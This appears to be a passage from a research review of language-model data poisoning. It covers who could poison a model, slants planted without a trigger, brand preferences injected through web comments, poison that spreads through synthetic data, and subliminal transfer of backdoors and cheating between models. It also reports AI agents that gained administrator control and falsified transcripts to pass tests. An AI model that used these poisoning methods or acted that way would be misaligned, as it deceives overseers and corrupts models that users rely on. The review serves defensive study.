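| Employee | Storage, filters and mixing | Colleagues, access controls, prosecution |
| State | Any of the above, through recruits or break-ins | Diplomatic cost if someone traces the attack |
| AI system | Text it writes, files it can reach | Depends on its permissions and on monitoring |

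Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers because states have the money, skills and strategic motive. A state can also combine attack routes, for instance by stealing a vendor's selection criteria and then recruiting a contractor to write text that meets them. Vendors with customers in rival countries may be especially attractive targets. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor wants Chinese AI developers as clients, so its systems could eventually hold data for competing developers in rival countries.

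Banerjee and Aarne rate terrorist groups as moderately likely to attempt poisoning, but expect them to manage only crude attacks on public datasets. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can make more money from theft and extortion. The Mercor breach fits that view, since the gang went straight to extortion. But criminals who have no use for write access can still sell it to someone who wants to alter the data.

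The number of documents an attack needs also limits who could carry it out. A contractor who writes five problems a day would produce 250 in ten working weeks, enough in principle for the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. But no contractor could write by hand the about 500,000 documents that Hu and colleagues used to plant a malicious command in an agent. A supplier, an employee with access to storage, or a model that generates training text could provide that many.

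Employees can alter the dataset in the last steps of the chain, after most of the checks. Banerjee and Aarne consider them moderately likely attackers and worry particularly about executives, who can override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers attract less attention and often have more direct access to the data. Either could change a filter or the data mixture as well as the text, and would know which changes a colleague is likely to review.

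AI systems are a newer addition to the list. Banerjee and Aarne considered whether a model with its own goals might tamper with its successor's training, but judged that current models probably lacked the ability. Since the July incident, at least part of that judgement is out of date. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of part of its research infrastructure, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents' transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they tried to influence any model's training. With that level of access, however, an agent might have been able to alter both a dataset and some of the records that investigators would use to find the change.

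Suppliers with their own interests may be the hardest to deal with, because they can serve those interests without breaking any rule. A software company that sells programming exercises could use its own products in most of the solutions. A publisher could license the articles that reflect its views and hold back the rest. Every document might be accurate, and the developer would have received what it paid for. These suppliers would gain much more from a model that prefers their products or shares their opinions with every user than from one with a secret trigger.

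## Changing a model's opinions without a trigger

A slant, such as a preference for one supplier's products, looks like an ordinary opinion, so a developer who finds one in a model may be unable to tell whether anybody planted it.

### What counts as a slant

The slant that a dataset gives a model on some subject is the average change it makes to the model's answers:

*slant = average over ordinary questions of (score with the dataset − score without it)*

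The score measures how far an answer favours one side. For example, it could be 1 if the model recommends tea and 0 if it recommends coffee. Ordinary questions are the ones users actually ask, in their usual words. If a model recommends tea 70% of the time after training on a dataset, and would have done so 50% of the time without it, the slant is 20 percentage points. The slant counts as poisoning only if someone shaped the data to produce it, which the formula does not measure.

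A backdoor barely affects this measure, because ordinary questions almost never contain its trigger. Accidental errors can affect it, since a model that learns a wrong date from a careless textbook may repeat it to everyone. But accidental errors don't consistently favour anyone, so they mostly cancel out over many questions, and errors that all favour the same company are harder to explain as accidents.

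An openly held editorial view differs from poisoning because the developer knows about it and can decide how much of it to include. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, make an editorial choice of their own by filtering Russian state propaganda out of its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites, among other reasons, a network of more than 190 pro-Russian propaganda websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024. This filter is not poisoning, even though it literally fits the description "deliberately altering training data to change what the model does", because the people responsible for the model made the change themselves and published it.

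Disclosure to the developer does not necessarily reach the user. Unlike a newspaper's readers, a chatbot's users do not know which paper shaped what they are reading. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes researchers who argue that this process "severs information and opinion from their source".

### A newspaper, a national workforce and a paid supplier

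If a developer licenses the archive of a newspaper known for favouring low taxes and trains a model on it, the archive can slant the model's opinions. This is not poisoning, because the journalists wrote for readers and not for a model.

The best measurements come from a much more extreme kind of press, media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues gave Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 additional pretraining on such media. After only 6,400 documents, when asked in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons. Both versions apparently went through instruction fine-tuning, so the slant survived at least that much post-training. However, the 80% figure measures how often the answers were more pro-government,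 not how much more, so slight differences on most questions could produce it.

Suppose all of a vendor's annotators come from one country. They write honest explanations of history, law and manners, and the model picks up their assumptions. Nobody intended this slant, so it isn't poisoning. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that a model's region of origin influences its answers through the choice of training data, the languages it supports and local moderation rules, but could not easily separate these causes.

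Governments may also affect a model's opinions. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese text differs from other text in humour and indirectness for reasons unrelated to politics, but that decades of censorship have also shaped it. Waight and colleagues write in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that governments may influence models inadvertently while trying to control what their own citizens read.

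A manufacturer pays the third supplier to favour its products, and the supplier hides the payment from the developer. This is poisoning even if every sentence is accurate, because the supplier chose the text to change what the model recommends. If the contract disclosed the sponsorship and the developer accepted it, the text would be closer to advertising, and the developer should explain the sponsorship to users.

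Any of these suppliers could deliver the same paragraph praising the same car. In the third case, it is poisoning because of a payment that the text doesn't mention.

### Repeating a false statement

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested whether repeated false statements can replace facts that a model has already learned. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on short texts about 52 facts. Each fact had a plausible false version, such as Marseille being the capital of France. The texts imitated encyclopedias, news, forums, social media and academic prose, and the share that gave the false version was 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%, depending on the experiment.

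The team measured a model's internal preference between the two answers as

*preference = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)*

where p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer after reading the question. A negative value means that the false answer has become the likelier one. They also classified the answers that the models wrote as true, false or ambiguous.

When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the texts were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The abstract's claim that poisoning of 50–100% flips over 55% of answers therefore holds only for the two highest poisoning levels. The share of ambiguous answers changed little, so the shift was mostly from correct answers to false ones.

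The models' answers tended to flip suddenly after a long period without change. When all the texts were false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 75 short texts per fact if the facts came up equally often. Early in training, the models could also give fluent explanations for their new answers. One wrote that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. Later, the false answers remained, but the explanations broke down into repetition. Correct answers also became rarer when the team asked the same questions in Russian, but more of the replies were ambiguous.

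This is the closest published setting to a corrupted late phase, because the models had already learned the facts and were still predicting the next token. But the training text covered only the 52 facts, which probably explains some of the breakdown. Even the lowest dose was 20,000 times the poison rate in the late phase of the running example. Churina and colleagues did not post-train the models afterwards.

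For a slant, though, the poisoned share of the material on that subject may be a better measure than the poisoned share of the whole phase. At the 10% dose, the models trained on nine true statements for every false one, but a real late phase may hardly mention the subject. If only 50 ordinary documents in the running example's late phase discuss a certain product, the 500 exposures to poisoned documents make up 91% of the model's training on it. With 5,000 ordinary documents, the share is 9%.

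Real corpora show the same gap between a source's overall share and its share of one subject. Waight and colleagues found close matches to Chinese state-coordinated media in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open web corpus. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24%. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces state media from 136 countries in pretraining corpora, so China is not a special case.

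An obscure subject should therefore be easier to slant, but Churina and colleagues found that, at equal exposure, common and concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones.

The poisoned documents do not need to look authentic to the model. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated documents about invented facts as highly synthetic in many domains, but still changed its beliefs when researchers trained it on them. Beliefs from training also seem sturdier than beliefs from a prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact held to it better under repeated pushback than models that received their facts in the prompt, even when researchers had trained the prompted models to accept such facts.

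### Brand preferences planted in web comments

Graf and colleagues used a more realistic dose and targeted a preference instead of a false fact. They considered an attacker who automatically posts comments on public websites. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into saved copies of web pages and ran these through the filters used for Olmo 3's main web corpus. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 72% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting pages survived filtering. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the corpus.

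Rewriting the text with a model, as developers often do to make synthetic data, gave only partial protection. It removed the signal of gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims, presumably because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

To measure the effect on models, the team used three pairs of rivals: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring the first company, put 40 of these into the pretraining data, and kept the other 20 for testing. The test compared the probability the model gave to an answer favouring the first company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. The score is how often the attacker's version got the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

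They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, with the poison spread through all of pretraining, and then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety data. Each cell in the table gives the percentage-point rise in the score over a clean model of the same size, before and after fine-tuning.

| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens poisoned | 0.01% | 0.1% | Share retained at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
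| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% |

At the highest dose, about 40% of the effect remained after fine-tuning in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. At the lowest dose, the largest model kept about 21% of a smaller initial effect. At every dose, the two largest models ended up only 1 to 3 points above the clean ones. There were 60 test questions in all, so differences that small could be due to chance.

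The lowest dose given to the largest model was about 520,000 tokens, almost exactly the amount that the 250 poisoned documents in the running example contribute over both passes. That dose shifted the model by 11 points before fine-tuning and about 2 points after it. If the same holds in a late phase, a few hundred documents could noticeably slant a pretrained model on a single comparison, but fine-tuning would remove most of the slant before users saw it.

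There are reasons not to rely on this. The largest model tested is small by current standards, and Zhang and colleagues found that biased comparisons persisted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The Llama 2 result from Waight and colleagues also suggests that such effects persist. Graf and colleagues do not establish why their larger models lost more. Larger models may learn more thoroughly from chat data to give balanced comparisons, in which case the outcome would depend on what the fine-tuning data contains.

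The table also gives a rough check on whether a slant depends on the share of poisoned data or the amount. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each trained on 260,000 to 290,000 poisoned tokens, and before fine-tuning they shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. The 150-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the largest model at 0.001% each trained on 520,000 to 600,000, and shifted by 16.0 and 11.2 points. Tenfold dilution made no clear difference in the first comparison and reduced the effect by about a third in the second. If only the share mattered, the effect should have fallen much more. This is weak evidence because model size also varied, but it counts against the idea that triggerless attacks always need a fixed share of the data.

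### Medical misinformation and dialect

A study of medical misinformation in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 had already used the lowest of these doses. Researchers at the hospital system NYU Langone simulated an attack on the Pile, an open training dataset, using false medical text written by a model. NYU Langone reports that corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the increase in harmful completions at 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

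The researchers also built a fact-checker that compares a model's answers with a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but nearly one in five of the answers it flagged was harmless. Such a tool suits medicine, where many claims have a settled answer, but it would not help with matters of opinion, such as which of two cars to choose.

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on clean examples plus 4 to 200 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with replies built on racial stereotypes. This is technically a backdoor with the dialect as its trigger, but for people who speak the dialect it is a slant, because they would encounter the bias in ordinary use.

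With 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000 clean ones, the larger model's toxicity score rose from 5.3 to 35.1 for prompts in the dialect and from 0.8 to 4.5 for the same prompts in standard English. But the results were erratic. With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones, the larger model scored only 2.4, below its clean level, while the smaller one reached 66.1. The study therefore shows that such a bias is possible, but not how much poisoned data reliably produces it.

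### Asking the right question

Anyone who asks the model about the subject can observe a bias that needs no trigger. Testers do not have to guess a secret string, as they would with a backdoor, and they would immediately notice an error such as naming Marseille as the capital of France.

Standard evaluations mostly do not test for what an attacker has changed. The medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models, and in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) a planted social bias typically moved scores on three reasoning and coding benchmarks by no more than 0.1 points. The choice of measure also matters. Abbas and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check for stereotypes, and it found them in replies that an automatic toxicity detector rated as mild. Testing only in standard English would have missed most of the effect with either measure.

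A smaller slant takes more questions to detect. Before fine-tuning, the most heavily poisoned 1.3-billion-parameter model in Graf and colleagues' study scored 71.5%, and the clean one scored 52.5%. About 100 independent questions per model would give an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. After fine-tuning, the poisoned model scored 54.0% and the clean one 51.3%, and the same test would need more than 5,000 questions per model.

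Those figures apply only if the developer already knows which companies to compare. A thousand companies form nearly 500,000 pairs. If a developer tested them all at the 5% level, about 25,000 would be flagged by chance alone. Many of the real differences would also have innocent causes. For example, a model trained on more French car magazines than German ones may favour Citroen even if nobody tampered with its data. A narrow slant that someone planted deliberately can be hard to distinguish from these other differences.

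The wording of the test can change which model looks worse. Tice and colleagues asked post-trained models questions that the training documents about AI behaviour had not covered. With bare instructions, models that had seen documents showing good AI behaviour only in the final 1% of training chose the bad action 9.1% of the time, compared with 12.8% for models that had seen them throughout. When the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the order reversed, with 10.6% for the models that saw the documents late and 5.9% for those that saw them throughout.

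### Why a neutral baseline is hard to define

The baseline for a question of fact is the true answer. When a model chooses between two companies, Graf and colleagues' measure treats 50% as even, but their clean models scored between 51% and 57%. Swapping the names makes the test symmetrical, but one company may still be better than the other, so a well-informed model might rightly score above or below 50%.

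Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples from the training data of three open model families, including Olmo 3's mid-training mix. Leaving out code and mathematics, they labelled 3.06% of the documents in that mix as left-leaning and 1.85% as right-leaning, a ratio of 1.66. The ratio was 1.77 in Olmo 3's main pretraining data and 6.28 in its supervised fine-tuning data. All three datasets leaned left, but the mid-training mix was the least lopsided.

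Equal numbers of documents from each side would not necessarily make the dataset neutral, because the mix would depend on how the classifier labelled them. On test articles, it correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Human readers also disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, two annotators reached 0.89 on whether a document supported environmental protection, but 0.48 on restrictive financial policy. Ceron and colleagues give the example of a text describing a country's tax system, which can read as plain information until a slight change makes it about the system's inefficiency.

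Ceron and colleagues also compared the data with the models' answers to 239 policy statements, each put to a model 2,160 times in varied wordings. Across eight policy areas, the positions in Olmo 3's mid-training mix correlated with those of the pretrained model at 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for the main pretraining data was about the same, at 0.92. Because the datasets contain largely similar positions, these correlations cannot show which dataset gave the model its views, or whether changing one would change the model. Ceron and colleagues consider true neutrality impossible and instead want developers to document what their data contains.

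A developer who defines slant as the change a dataset makes doesn't need a neutral answer, but does need to choose what to train on instead of that dataset. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a companion page to the study of Chinese media, compares scripted state media with other state-controlled media and with ordinary web text. All three made Llama 2's answers about China more favourable to the government, and scripted media had the largest effect. A developer who compared the trained model only with the original would therefore have attributed to state scripts a shift that ordinary web text also produces. The result also depends on the opinions in the replacement text. Replacing a conservative newspaper with a liberal one measures the difference between the two papers, while replacing it with mathematics measures the effect of training on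 any news at all.

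## How synthetic data can carry hidden influence

Synthetic data can carry traces of the behaviour of the model that generated it. These traces are harder to find by reading the text than the opinions in a licensed archive of articles. In some experiments, a model trained on lists containing only numbers picked up a preference for a particular animal from the model that had generated the lists.

### The synthetic-data pipeline

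A developer who wants exam questions for the last stage of pretraining might start with a seed such as a web page about photosynthesis. The developer prompts a generator model to turn the page into a question with a worked answer, and a filter, often another model, discards malformed or wrong answers. An engineer then decides how much of the finished dataset goes into the training mixture.

| Step | Who or what controls it | How someone could corrupt it |
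|---|---|---|
| Seed | Authors of the source text | Plant a claim on a page likely to become a seed |
| Generator | The model's developer and whoever hosts it | Poison the model, or swap it for another version |
| Prompt | The pipeline's engineers | Change an instruction so that every answer favours one product |
| Filter | The engineers, or the developer of the judging model | Bias the choice of which sound documents to keep |
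| Mixture | The training team | Raise the share of an affected dataset |

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker who compromises the generator or any other stage of the pipeline can insert backdoors, and synthetic datasets are usually too large to check in full. The risk is greater when the generator is another company's model, trained on unknown data.

A contractor can write a few hundred documents, but a single model can generate billions of tokens. If one model wrote all 10 million documents in the running example, a planted behaviour that appeared in one document in 40,000 would produce the 250 poisoned documents, and the attacker would not need access to the dataset.

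A compromised filter can do harm without changing any of the text it selects. In one experiment from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers from public datasets and kept those for which telling a model to love owls raised its preference for the better-rated answer the most. With some datasets and settings, small models given preference training on these pairs then mentioned owls more often in their stories.

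### Content that the generator states openly

The simplest way synthetic data can influence a model is through what the text openly says. If a generator has learned that Marseille is the capital of France, it will write this whenever a seed is about French cities. Tice and colleagues used synthetic documents of this kind, about AI behaviour. In their mid-training runs, most of the change in the model's choices came early in the phase, so if a developer dropped such a dataset halfway through, the model would probably retain much of its effect.

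Anyone who searches the dataset for the right subject can find such content. It also stays within that subject, unless an attacker designed it to spread.

### Planted text that spreads to other subjects

In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning passes from one model to the next through synthetic data. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a few thousand examples, 2% of them poisoned. They then had the model answer ordinary questions from public datasets and counted how many answers contained the planted content.

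Ordinary poison rarely spread into synthetic data. Liang and colleagues report that it affected less than 0.1% of answers, although their tables include several higher values, up to 1.1%. They attribute the low rate to people seldom asking about the poisoned subject. In collections totalling 4.3 million questions, the subjects they checked accounted for at most 0.24% of the questions in any collection. Poisoning the generator more heavily would not help an attacker much, because the attacker does not choose the questions.

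A rate of 0.02% is less reassuring if an attack needs a fixed number of documents. At that rate, the generator would put planted text into 2,000 of the 10 million documents in the running example, eight times the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. This extrapolation is rough because the rate probably reflects a single answer out of about 5,000. Copied responses would also do little to create a backdoor unless they included the trigger.

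Late-stage datasets are also more specialised than a general collection of questions. A generator with a planted preference for one software library would have many chances to favour that library when writing programming exercises. The 1.1% rate is consistent with this concern, because it came from a false mathematical fact paired with a dataset of reasoning problems.

Liang and colleagues then designed poison to spread through synthetic data by embedding the planted content in otherwise normal answers on unrelated subjects. This taught the model to add the content almost anywhere. The table gives one version of each attack. "Success" is the attack success rate in the poisoned generator, and "spread" is the share of its synthetic answers that contained the planted content.

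| Planted behaviour | Ordinary poison, success | Ordinary poison, spread | Embedded poison, success | Embedded poison, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False mathematical fact | 100% | 0.22% | 94.7% | 62.4% |
| Biased recommendation | 5.3% | 0.06% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Backdoor, unsafe answers | 85.9% | 0.05% | 89.9% | 64.5% |
| Backdoor, negative tone | 99.5% | 0.15% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Backdoor, refusal | 100% | 0.02% | 58.3% | 56.9% |

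Embedding weakened some of the backdoors in the generator itself. Mixing equal parts ordinary and embedded poison restored the success rate to 100% for the negative-tone and refusal backdoors, and the planted content still appeared in more than 70% of answers.

Liang and colleagues describe attack success rates in models trained on the synthetic answers as "comparable" to those in the poisoned models that generated them. They also trained five successive generations of models, each on text from the previous one. Ordinary poison became much less effective after the first generation, while embedded poison stayed about as effective and sometimes became more effective.

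An attack this aggressive would be easy to notice. If 60% of a dataset's documents contained the same out-of-place claim, the chance of reading ten at random without seeing it would be about one in 10,000. Some generators even corrected the false claim, giving the wrong value for a constant and then adding that the value belonged to a different constant. The attack would be more dangerous if a much lower rate of spread still affected the next model, but these experiments do not settle whether it would.

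### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass between models through text that has no visible connection to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the central experiment with openly available models and most of the original code.

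The researchers gave a model, the teacher, a hidden instruction to love a particular animal. The teacher then continued 30,000 short lists of numbers. The researchers discarded every continuation that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on these continuations and asked it to name its favourite animal.

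A change in the student's answer could be a side effect of training on numbers. As a control, the researchers trained a second student in the same way on lists from a model that had received no instruction. The difference between the two students' answers is the effect of the teacher's trait.

That difference was sometimes very large. When the trait was a preference for a politician, one student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But some students became less likely to name the teacher's preferred animal, and the Ministral model was almost unaffected. Chess moves also carried the traits, though more weakly than numbers. A simple classifier could hardly distinguish the lists of a teacher that preferred pandas from the control's, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.50.

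A preference for a particular animal is harmless, but other traits can spread in the same way. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a bias towards one answer letter in multiple-choice questions transferred in seven of eight models, with effects ranging from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes acquired a trait similar but not identical to the teacher's, so a developer who tested only for the teacher's exact trait could miss the change.

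Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, went much further, transferring skills, a backdoor and a tendency to cheat:

| Trait | Training text | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 26.6% for a control |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Number lists | 23.5% with such a name | 0.0% with a man's name or none |
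| Cheating at computer chess | Number lists | 58.3% of games | 10.9% for the original model |

In the backdoor and chess experiments, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of on its written text alone. This form of distillation conveys much more information per token. The backdoor also transferred through ordinary written lists, but this took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the success rate peaked at 17.0%.

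### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains the effect. Suppose the teacher and student start from identical weights, and the teacher then acquires a trait through a small change *d* in those weights. The student trains to imitate the teacher's outputs on some unrelated input. Let *J* be the matrix of numbers that measure how fast each output on that input changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. In the simplest case, where the student minimises the squared difference between the outputs, its first training step is

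*step ≈ η × Jᵀ × J × d*

where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

*d · step ≈ η × |Jd|²*

which cannot be negative, because it is a square. The student therefore moves at least slightly in the teacher's direction, unless the trait makes no difference at all to the outputs on that input. If the teacher acquired its love of owls through a gradient step, the student's imitation also makes it love owls a little more, even though the input had nothing to do with owls.

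The guarantee holds only for one small step from shared weights, and it gives the direction of the change but not its size. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not cover the rest of training once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. A dataset of written text also contains only samples of the teacher's outputs, not the full probabilities, so the gradient is the same on average but much noisier. This may be why the backdoor needed so many more lists.

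In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens after the first training step, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. One network, the teacher, was trained to recognise digits. A second, the student, was then trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the students averaged 55% accuracy on real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

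The overlap with the teacher's trait was tiny but persistent, and positive at 78% of the training steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the mechanism in the theorem causes the effect, at least in small networks.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that, in language models, the teacher's instruction acts like a constant push on its internal activity, and that training on the teacher's numbers gradually builds the same push into the student. Dubiński and colleagues found that such a push could not fully reproduce the skills their students had learned. Their best one reached 48.8% on letter counting and got no answers right when the count was higher than any in training. The explanation may therefore fit simple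 preferences better than skills.

### The dispute over adapters

Most experiments on subliminal learning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights. Developers normally update all the weights in pretraining, so an effect that exists only with LoRA would hardly matter for late-stage data.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that subliminal learning results from LoRA fine-tuning. In their experiments, the effect peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the standard instructions from its training, but in 12.9% without them, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

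Feng and colleagues have since shown that the amount of data explains much of this. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, and a fully trained one only 3%. With 500,000 different lists, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times was much less effective than adding new ones. The peak at intermediate ranks vanished once they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank.

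These results weaken the case that full pretraining is safe, since late-stage synthetic datasets often contain millions of different documents. However, Feng and colleagues reported each student's results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, and a developer would choose the rate for other reasons. Their students also trained only on the teacher's lists, whereas a late phase mixes synthetic text with plenty of other material. The models that generate this text usually have much milder traits than a teacher instructed to love cats.

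Penalties that kept the student close to its starting weights also strengthened transfer. The weight decay used in pretraining is a similar penalty, but it pulls weights towards zero instead of towards their values at the start of the phase, so the finding may not apply to it.

### Transfer between unrelated models

The theorem gives no guarantee for models with different starting weights, and early tests suggested that nothing would transfer between them. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, according to Dubiński and colleagues. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on text from a letter-counting Qwen teacher, it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for the control. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

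*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives an intuitive explanation for why a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference for owls from the teacher's numbers only if the two models have the same internal structure. The preference changes the numbers in an essentially arbitrary way that depends on the teacher's weights, so a student with a different structure can't connect the changes to owls.

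Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that shared weights help a lot but are not necessary. They studied small pretrained models that had not been post-trained, which makes this the closest work to pretraining so far. Across many training settings, they counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more than every control did. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming that animal among those students.

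| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
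| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

This does not contradict the theorem, which gives sufficient conditions for transfer to begin but does not rule it out in other cases. Part of the signal seems to be a simple bias towards certain numbers, which an unrelated model could pick up. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while OLMo students retained only 5% to 36%.

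The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability, so these figures may overstate what would happen in practice.

Hidden influence passes between model families more easily through richer text than through lists of numbers. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, stories and code from a biased teacher increased social bias in Llama, Mistral and OLMo students. Phantom Transfer also works across families, and Feng and colleagues note that later investigators traced its effect to faint hints in the wording. Because late-stage data is mostly prose and code, such hints are probably a more important channel between unrelated models than the one seen with number lists.

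### When a model writes data for its successor

A developer's earlier model may pass its traits to a successor through synthetic data without anyone intending it. How easily this happens probably depends on whether the successor starts from the earlier model's weights.

If the developer gives an existing checkpoint a new late phase of training, the model that generates the data and the new model may share most of their training history. Nearly all the strong results come from pairs like this. If the earlier model has learned to cheat on tests and then writes thousands of exercises, the chess experiment suggests that its successor could become more inclined to cheat even when every exercise is honest. But the teacher in that experiment cheated in nearly every game because the researchers had steered it to do so, and Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much the effect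 matters in production.

Evidence suggests the effect is much weaker if the successor starts from new random weights. Choosing new starting weights for each generation would be an easy precaution. Different starting weights clearly reduced transfer between models trained on the same text, but made little difference between OLMo models trained on different text. Models of different sizes cannot share starting weights anyway.

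A model's ability to pass on a trait also differs from its ability to acquire one. In small Pythia models, transfer through number lists was weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, partly because later checkpoints acquired traits more readily as students. This could make models particularly susceptible to hidden influence from synthetic data late in pretraining. However, when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, transfer appeared early in pretraining and did not jump later.

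With that method, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The preference transferred from the smallest Pythia model to all the larger ones up to 2.8 billion parameters, but much less in the other direction. A developer therefore cannot assume that a small generator is harmless to a bigger model, especially if the bigger model is trained to match the generator's probabilities, which can reveal the trait even when the text does not. In a related experiment, removing the names of animals from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer.

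Traits that a student model visibly inherits from its teacher may matter more than hidden influence. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that a student can develop an exaggerated version of its teacher's social biases, and that the effect compounds with each round of generation. Some experiments test this by training a fresh model each round, and others by training one model repeatedly on its own output. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) studies gender bias in both settings, using short biographies of people in 28 professions. Training a fresh model can remove traits stored in the weights, but not opinions that the generator writes into the data.

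### What rewriting can remove

Synthetic data can also protect a model. A generator that rewrites a web page replaces its exact wording, which can destroy a rare trigger or a passage of gibberish. Graf and colleagues found that most planted claims survive rewriting. Hidden traits may be easier to remove than claims, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites earlier experiments in which paraphrasing the text or shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal.

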